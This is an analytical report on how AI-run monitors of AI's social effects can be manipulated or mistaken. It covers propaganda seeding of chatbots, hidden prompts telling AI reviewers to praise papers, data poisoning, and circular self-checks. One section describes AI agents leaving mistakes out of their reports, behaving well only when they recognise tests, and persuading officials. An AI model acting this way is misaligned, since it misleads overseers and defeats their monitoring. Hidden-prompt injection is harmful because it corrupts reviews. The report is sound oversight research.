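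The later study is also limited. It asked 13 questions 32 times each, which gives good evidence about those questions but much less about any others. Its average also hides a large difference between products. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, Grok cited it six times, and Copilot cited it 28 times, in 27 percent of its answers. A monitor built on Copilot would therefore have been much more exposed to Pravda than one built on ChatGPT.

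Grooming and data voids are also harder to separate than the study's title suggests, because a propagandist can deliberately publish where nobody else does. A NewsGuard author writing in Lawfare describes data voids as one way propaganda reaches AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target them, but doubt that Pravda does, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. They are probably right about Pravda's methods, but whether a false story filled the gap by design makes no difference to someone relying on the AI system's answer.

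### How the choice of questions sets the result

The clearest evidence on how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question about each of five topics, in five languages. The malicious questions were demands for material to support a fixed opinion, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. The chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased ones and 24 percent of answers to malicious ones. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

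The overall figure was 18 percent, but only because each kind of question made up a third of the test. In general,

overall rate = sum over the kinds of question of (share of questions × rate for that kind)

If 90 percent of real questions were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the overall rate would be 12 percent. The American Sunlight Project used the 18 percent figure to estimate that people in the European Union receive at least 504,060 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. Using the rate for neutral questions instead gives about 308,000. The project calls its estimate conservative for other reasons, including that it assumes people who use chatbots for news do so only once a month. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of questions users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregated figures.

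Results from 2026 vary just as widely. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test by the British think tank Demos, which based its questions on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. Five companies' models rejected or debunked the claims in 52 percent of answers. Another 16.6 percent could have served as propaganda, and 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in answers to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. With so few queries, the true rate could be from about 1 to 22 percent.

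The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index, which built its questions from known data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. "Repeated" includes answers that named the source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 percent, so about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of Mistral's would have misled a trusting reader. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. It variously found no evidence, reported the claim with a warning, reported it without one, and stated it as fact.

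These findings matter more for monitors than for ordinary users, because a monitor looking for a new or rare effect will often be searching where there is little reliable coverage. The automated intelligence system that Forethought proposes, for example, would be most useful for subjects that newspapers haven't covered yet. OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying that the model tested had been retired and was available only through its API, not in ChatGPT. That is less reassuring for people who build monitors, because they usually use models through an API, without whatever protections the developer has added to its consumer product.

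### Propaganda in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the number of English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Pew Research Center and others have sampled this web archive to estimate the spread of AI text. A single snapshot of the archive holds roughly 2 billion pages, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of the network's pages. The network therefore doesn't threaten estimates of AI's share of the web, but it could badly distort a study of what the web contains about one disputed event in Ukraine.

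It is harder to tell whether models learn from such pages. DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, gave a large Meta model the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But in the same test, the model did not reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, which suggests that Meta had filtered them out or that the model hadn't memorised them. The researchers couldn't test Pravda properly because the Meta model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

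DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It would probably be harder to change a model's account of a war that thousands of other documents describe.

The evidence that people try to influence AI systems is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. Internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm, describe networks of fake reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026). Alyukov and colleagues had already warned that Kremlin operators often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

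### How to create a false trend, or hide a real one

Most monitors in use sort the articles or posts given to them, so they count a false story like any other. Suppose a monitor finds 100 genuine AI incidents a month, and somebody invents ten more and publishes each on 150 websites. If the monitor merges the copies correctly, its total rises to 110. If it treats every copy as a separate incident, the total rises to 1,600. The larger error is easier to notice. Even with copies merged correctly, a propagandist who invented ten more incidents each month than the month before would produce a steady rise that looks natural.

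Small counts are the easiest to distort. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 65 scheming-related incidents on X in the first month it covered, and some of those posts may already have been inauthentic. Thirty convincing fakes would have raised the total by nearly half. People who believe a fake can also repeat it, and then no single account or website is responsible for the trend.

Someone can hide a real trend without removing any evidence. For example, generating 250 harmless news events about AI products for every 1,000 real ones would reduce the OECD's figure for incidents as a share of AI news by a fifth. Others besides governments have a reason to try. Nilsson-Julien describes a growing industry, generative engine optimisation, that helps brands influence chatbots' answers. Demos fears that others could use these firms' techniques on behalf of states, though it does not accuse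 the firms themselves of doing so.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The second case involves text that changes how a model judges a document but not what a human reader sees. Scientists review each other's papers before publication, and some now hand part of this work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the instructions by purpose. At least ten papers contained instructions to give a positive review, and three contained instructions to recommend acceptance.

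*PhantomLint* (2025), a study of software for detecting hidden instructions to AI models, reports that the organisers of ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, found such instructions in papers they had originally accepted. The researchers found further preprints containing hidden instructions and notified the editors about one that appeared to be under review. They also found hidden instructions in theses, blog posts and many CVs, almost all of which told the model to recommend hiring the candidate.

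Institutions and researchers disagreed about how serious this was. The South Korean university KAIST told Nikkei that it had not known about the instructions in its researchers' papers, did not tolerate them and would draw up guidelines on AI. One of its researchers said he would withdraw a paper. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it. Hidden text can do this, and *PhantomLint* describes examples meant only to reveal that a model had processed a document. But an instruction to praise the paper would also benefit its authors if nobody noticed.

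Seventeen papers are a tiny fraction of those posted online each year, and finding an instruction in a paper doesn't show that any reviewer's chatbot followed it. But the case does show that some authors have a motive and an opportunity to influence AI systems that read their work. A monitor that summarises research on AI's effects would read papers whose authors want it to rate their evidence highly, and one that sorts company reports would read documents from firms that want their failures to look minor.

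If some authors succeeded in using hidden text to mislead the monitor, its sensitivity would fall. Suppose the number of harmful incidents described in company reports rises from 100 to 125 in a year, while the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80 to 64 percent. It will count 80 incidents both times and miss the increase. Unlike a false news story, hidden text affects only the machine. A person who reads the same report will label it correctly, so comparing human and model labels can expose the problem.

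### When an AI model is the source of the influence

So far, attempts to influence AI readers have come from people. A capable AI model could also affect a monitor in three ways.

One way to influence an AI monitor is to change the evidence it reads. Models already write much of that evidence, including web pages, posts and the records that agents keep of their own work. After the agent in the matplotlib case published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, anyone searching for his name could find the agent's version of events. An agent could also leave a mistake out of its report on a task, and a monitor that reads only the report would miss it. This could happen without any plan to deceive the monitor, since the model may have learned that people prefer reports of success.

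The second route is to behave differently when observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. If models behave better in tests, a monitor based on tests will underestimate misbehaviour and can show a false improvement. Suppose that agents misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks every year, but never when they recognise a test. If they recognise 20 percent of tests in the first year and 60 percent in the second, the measured rate will fall from 1.6 to 0.8 percent.

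Monitors that sample ordinary use are harder for a model to fool by behaving well only when it is watched, because it cannot easily tell which conversations will be analysed. If it assumed that any conversation might be read, it would have to behave well in all of them, which is what developers want. It could still try to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

The third route is to persuade the people who read the results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These findings apply most directly when an official discusses a monitor's results with the model that produced them, and much less to a table of numbers on a website. A persuasive model could lead the official to a wrong decision without falsifying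 any figures, for example by describing a 2 percent fall in employment as a stable labour market or by giving good reasons to wait for next month's data.

There is no known case of an AI model corrupting a society-wide monitor by any of these routes. But few monitors have the regular human checks that would reveal one, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

### Defences

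The simplest defence against propaganda sites is to exclude them. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude and found that it reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to 1, out of 34 matched answers. There is no evidence yet that the list made the answers more accurate. They agreed with the false claims about as often either way (10 and 13 of 34), though 34 answers are too few to detect a modest improvement.

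Developers can filter training data in the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to do this. Developers can block a website at any time, but they cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it, so the filtering has to happen before training.

A list of propaganda sites misses material that unlisted sites republish. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Somebody must also decide which sites belong on the list. A monitor that studies propaganda should label the listed sites instead of deleting them, because deletion would remove the material it is trying to measure.

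Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent. The Pravda network can turn a story from a single Telegram channel into 150 apparent confirmations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, the comments that users add to correct misleading posts. A monitor should therefore trace each report to its origin and count origins instead of pages. It is safer still to combine sources that collect their information in different ways, such as news reports, a household survey and hospital records, because somebody who can plant a story in one usually cannot plant it in the others.

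People should also label random samples without announcing which items they will check. If authors or models can identify those items in advance, they can behave well only on them. Random samples work best for detecting widespread manipulation. If one paper in 100 contains hidden instructions, a random sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If it is one in 1,000, the chance falls to 18 percent, and software that searches every paper for hidden text is more useful. Neither check reveals a well-made false story, since a human reader may believe it too. The reader would have to call the people involved or look for records of the event.

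Records that are expensive to falsify offer the strongest protection. Anybody can publish a fake post for almost nothing, but raising total employment by 1 percent in Stanford's payroll sample of at least 3.5 million people would require inventing at least 35,000 employees, along with their wages and tax deductions, at firms that had used the payroll company for years. Tax records are also hard to fake on a large scale because false entries cost money and can lead to prosecution. These records cover employment and income well, but nothing comparable exists for people's beliefs or for how often AI systems deceive their users.

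Even the job trackers are only partly protected from manipulation, because their exposure scores draw on conversations with Claude. If an occupation rarely comes up in those conversations, a few thousand more about its tasks might be enough to move it into the exposed group.

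## How the cases compare, and when trusting an AI monitor is circular

The monitors described so far differ in how soon their figures appear and in who could catch their mistakes. The table compares them with the official American payroll count and the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's measure of how much of its own research and development (R&D) Claude carries out. Each delay runs from the last date the data cover to publication, and most are approximate.

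| Case | Run by | Records held by | Judging model | Outside check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, January edition | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude | None on the labels | About two months |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude | A separate review, heavily redacted | Two to three weeks |
| California's tracker | California Policy Lab and the state | The state | ChatGPT (ties only) and Claude | Six known mass layoffs | A month or less |
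| Canaries study | Stanford | ADP | GPT-4 and Claude | National surveys, Census records | One to two months |
| Web study | Pew Research Center | Common Crawl | Open Pangram | Pages from before ChatGPT | A few months at most |
| Web study | Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive | Pangram v3 | Others can repeat it | At least seven months |
| Incidents monitor | OECD | Event Registry | Three OpenAI models | No published error rates | One to four days |
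| Scheming on X | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | X | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two experts, 52 posts | About a month |
| Official payroll count | Bureau of Labor Statistics | The same bureau | None | Tax records, once a year | About three weeks |

### Whether AI monitors are faster

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact among the things struggling to keep up with AI. Most AI monitors don't publish figures sooner than ordinary statistics come out, which they would need to do to solve this problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes its payroll count, without a language model, about three weeks after the pay period it asks employers about. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience took about a month to publish its count of scheming reports.

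Anthropic's own studies are slower still. Anthropic (2026) published its analysis of November's conversations on January 15. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and came out on June 16, when the oldest sessions were about eight months old.

Most of this time probably goes to human work, such as revising the questions, checking the answers and writing the report, rather than to the model's reading. The OECD's monitor is much faster because its models publish entries within days, but some of those entries are questionable and the OECD gives no error rates. Cutting human review makes a monitor faster but removes the people who would notice its mistakes.

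How often a monitor publishes matters as much as the delay. A change that begins just after one edition's data end will not show up until the next edition, so

longest wait = time between readings + publication delay

A change can take up to five months to show up in quarterly readings published after a two-month delay, but less than two months in monthly readings published after three weeks. Forum posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT appeared six months before press coverage, and a five-month wait would have used up most of that lead. By November 16, 2026, Anthropic's page for the Economic Index had gone 143 days without an update. In that time, California's tracker, which counts benefit claims every month, has added data through October.

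Official figures are much slower for occupations, because each estimate combines three years of survey answers. If employment in an occupation suddenly fell by 12 percent and stayed at the lower level, an estimate that weighted each year equally would show a fall of only 4 percent after the first year. California and Stanford can report on occupations within weeks, but that speed comes from benefit claims and payroll records, not from AI.

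AI monitors are clearly faster only where no official data series exists, as with AI text on the web or agents that ignore instructions. Elsewhere, speed is little reason to accept a monitor that no outsider has checked.

### Checking a gauge only against itself

An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* credits the philosopher William Alston with this use of the term. His main example is sense perception. Someone could try to show that perception is reliable by collecting many perceptual beliefs and calculating what share were true, but the only way to check them seems to be to use perception again.

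This differs from an ordinary circular argument because the conclusion is not one of the premises, but defending the premises requires assuming the conclusion. Suppose Claude labels 1,000 conversations, and a researcher then asks it whether each label is right. Claude approves 970, so the researcher reports 97 percent accuracy. The researcher never assumed outright that Claude is reliable, but if anyone challenges one of the 970 approvals, the only defence is that Claude is good at judging labels.

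Alston thought such arguments could justify their conclusions despite being circular. On his view, a belief is justified if it comes from a source that is in fact reliable, even if no one has shown that the source is reliable. A person with good eyesight can therefore use it to reach a justified belief that it is good. But he also saw that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same argument, so it doesn't help anyone tell which sources to trust. In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva report that these arguments disquieted Alston even though he accepted them, and argue that he was right to be disquieted.

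Jonathan Vogel (2000) described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is very reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she has a perfect record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. Roxanne's conclusion is true, and every step came from a reliable process, but she hasn't tested the gauge, because one jammed at full would have given her an equally perfect record.

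Vogel thought the example counted against any theory of knowledge that lets Roxanne's reasoning succeed. Stewart Cohen (2002) argued more generally that knowledge about reliability comes too easily on any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. Requiring them to establish its reliability first would avoid this, but they would need a second source to do that, and a third to check the second. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, they would either reason in a circle or know nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may be no fully satisfactory solution.

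An AI monitor is more like a fuel gauge than like eyesight, because the people who use it can manage without it. Humans can't step outside perception altogether, but Roxanne could test the gauge by running the tank dry, adding ten litres at a petrol station and seeing what it reads. Likewise, a ministry can check an AI monitor by asking people to read some of the conversations.

Self-checks can still expose a bad monitor. Suppose a model labels each conversation yes or no twice, and the two labels differ for 20 percent of conversations. One label in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 10 percent of all its labels are wrong. But if the labels always match, the monitor could still have any error rate.

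### Four ways a check can fail to be independent

A check can rely on the same model, developer, training data or controlled records as the thing it checks. Removing one of these dependencies often leaves the others.

When Claude grades whether its own conversations succeeded, it is checking its own work. Anthropic could use a rival's model as the grader, but leading models from different companies share nearly as many errors as models from the same company. They probably learned some of those errors from the same web pages and books. A person can notice a mistake that all the models learned from their training data, unless the person learned it from the same sources.

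Even if the model makes no mistakes, the developer can influence the result by writing the questions, choosing the categories and deciding when to publish. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low-quality unless the incentives are right. They also point to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries where governments offered companies full confidentiality.

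Control of the records is the hardest dependency to remove. Even an independent auditor that used no AI tools would depend on Anthropic to supply conversations with Claude. Stein and colleagues note that governments relying on voluntary cooperation may hear most from the companies that are most willing to share. They describe two arrangements in Britain that could help. Payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office compel businesses to answer surveys. Payment records could show how much people spend on chatbots without help from the developers, although they would miss people who use the free versions.

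The job trackers' employment data do well by this standard because no AI developer controls them, but the exposure scores do not, because they are based on Anthropic's statistics.

### Anthropic rates its own automation

The R&D Automation Index has nearly all of these dependencies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports it alongside figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power. The index's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

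In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1 percent in February. It worked at AL3 or above in more than 90 percent, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic rated this with its own models.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters a lot because most of the work lies just below it. If AL3 and AL4 together make up 90 percent of the work, and Claude wrongly rates one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4, then the true AL4 share would be about 19 percent. The other seven points of the reported share would be misrated AL3 work, a tenth of the remaining 71 percent. AL4 would still have risen a lot since February. A larger error could explain more of the rise, and asking Claude to rate the same work again wouldn't reveal it.

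The figures on oversight are even harder to interpret. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any given time, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That rate could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of the bad behaviour. Anthropic's systems also flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and send about 50 of the most urgent to people. Checking those 50 can't show how much the systems failed to flag.

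Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February assessment of the risks of automated R&D and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how staff used the models, and METR criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

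METR later got much deeper access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed Anthropic's researchers, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

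Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up.

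His reason is plausible, but it doesn't make the conclusions easier to verify. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't tell whether METR chose the best ones. The review is still worth much more than Anthropic's ratings alone. METR relied partly on interviews with people, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it wouldn't automatically approve whatever the company submitted.

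### How much a reassuring report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is harming the job prospects of school leavers. Its monitor reports "fine" 95 percent of the time when there is no harm. How much a report of "fine" should reassure the government depends on how often the monitor would also report "fine" if there were harm.

Of 1,000 such situations, 300 would be bad and 700 good. The monitor reports "fine" in 665 of the good ones. If its sensitivity is 80 percent, it also reports "fine" in 60 of the bad ones. Then 60 of its 725 "fine" reports are wrong, so the chance of harm after such a report falls from 30 to 8 percent. If its sensitivity is only 10 percent, it reports "fine" in 270 of the bad ones. Then 270 of 935 "fine" reports are wrong, so the chance of harm falls only to 29 percent and the government learns almost nothing.

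| Monitor's sensitivity | "Fine" in bad cases | Chance of harm after "fine" | Chance of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | 29% | 46% |

Even the poor monitor's alarms deserve attention. It produces 30 true alarms and 35 false ones, so an alarm raises the estimated chance of harm from 30 to 46 percent. An AI monitor that shares the watched system's faults may be similar. It misses most of what goes wrong, but its alarms are still worth investigating. This holds only while false alarms are rare. If the poor monitor also raised an alarm in 10 percent of the good cases, it would be equally likely to raise one in good and bad cases, and its alarms would be worthless too.

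In practice the government may not know which monitor it has. Suppose it considers the two equally likely. After one report of "fine", the chance of harm is 20 percent, and the chance that the government has the poor monitor rises from 50 to 56 percent, because the poor monitor reports "fine" more often. If the government asks about ten unrelated matters, each with a 30 percent chance of being bad, and the answer is "fine" every time, the chance that it has the poor monitor reaches 93 percent. Someone who reasoned like Roxanne would count those ten reports as ten successes for the monitor.

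A few known cases are enough to tell the two monitors apart. In a test on five situations that people already know to be bad, the good monitor will catch exactly four about 41 percent of the time, while the poor one will do so in about one of every 2,000 such tests.

Finding suitable test cases is harder. Researchers can test a tracker on mass layoffs that made the news, as Hyman and colleagues did in California, or write artificial conversations on known topics, as Anthropic did for Clio. But a monitor could detect all of these conspicuous or tidy examples and still miss a slow decline in hiring or a gradual change in what people believe. Researchers have no collection of past societies that AI harmed in less obvious ways on which to test it.

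### Whether human institutions do any better

A good reply to the charge of circularity is that human institutions routinely check themselves too. Scientists review other scientists, newspapers report on the press, and statistical agencies audit their own surveys. If Alston is right, people can't show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point. Demanding wholly independent proof would therefore rule out every way of learning anything, so it isn't an objection to AI in particular.

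The reply answers anyone who rejects AI monitors merely because AI is involved, but it doesn't justify relying on a monitor's assessment of itself when better evidence is available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has such evidence for its monthly payroll survey, which it corrects once a year using records from the unemployment insurance taxes that employers pay. The bureau handles both sets of figures, but they can go wrong in different ways, since a firm that ignores the survey still has to pay its taxes.

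An imperfect outside check can still be useful if its errors are largely unrelated to the monitor's. People who label conversations get tired and disagree with one another, but their mistakes overlap much less than language models' mistakes do. The search for independent checks can reasonably stop at a source that nobody has a particular reason to doubt, at least until someone finds such a reason.

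The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that if someone has a specific reason to think a source is unreliable, more evidence from that source can't remove the doubt, because the reason applies to everything the source supplies. The experiments on shared errors give people such a reason when a language model judges whether another model's answers are correct, but a much weaker one when a model only sorts conversations by topic. People can therefore be stricter about requiring outside evidence in the first case without treating every use of AI as suspect.

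### When AI enters the outside checks

Outside checks will become less independent if the people who run them also hand their work to AI. How much this matters depends on which part they hand over.

Official statistics can keep much of their independence. Suppose California dropped its outdated list of occupations, let claimants describe their jobs in their own words and had a language model choose the category. The model might well make fewer mistakes than the list. But if the same model also rated occupations for exposure, it could make the same mistake about a job in both tasks. Those mistakes wouldn't affect the total number of claims, because each would still come from a person applying for benefits. For a breakdown by occupation, people would need to recheck a sample of the descriptions.

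Incident databases depend on journalism, which is more vulnerable. A reporter who phones the people involved and asks for documents adds new evidence. But a newspaper may just use AI to rewrite a post from X, and an incident database may then treat the article as confirmation of the post, even though it adds no evidence. Russell and colleagues found that AI use in American newspapers is widespread and rarely disclosed, so readers often can't tell how an article was produced. An article written with AI can still be useful evidence, since the reporter may have done all the interviews and used a chatbot only to edit the prose.

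Research already has some of the same difficulty. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience used Claude in its review of duplicate incidents, and METR used it in its study of time savings. Some peer reviewers also use chatbots, so a study that relied on a language model could pass review by a similar one without either the researchers or the reviewer reading the original material closely.

An example shows why this loss of independence can be hard to see. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful developments. Human checkers also catch 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. The checkers find 16 of the 20 that the monitor misses, so both miss only four. Both catch 64, so they agree on 68 of the 100.

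Now suppose the checkers hand half of the cases, chosen at random, to the same model that the monitor uses, and it gives the same answers as before. People see only about ten of the 20 developments the monitor missed and catch eight of them, so 12 now go unnoticed. Yet agreement between the checkers and the monitor rises to 84 out of 100, because the model's answers always match the monitor's. Someone who saw only the published agreement rate would think the monitor had improved.

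Users of the check could avoid this mistake if they knew which cases people had judged. The checkers could then publish a separate agreement rate for those cases, which in this example would still be 68 percent.
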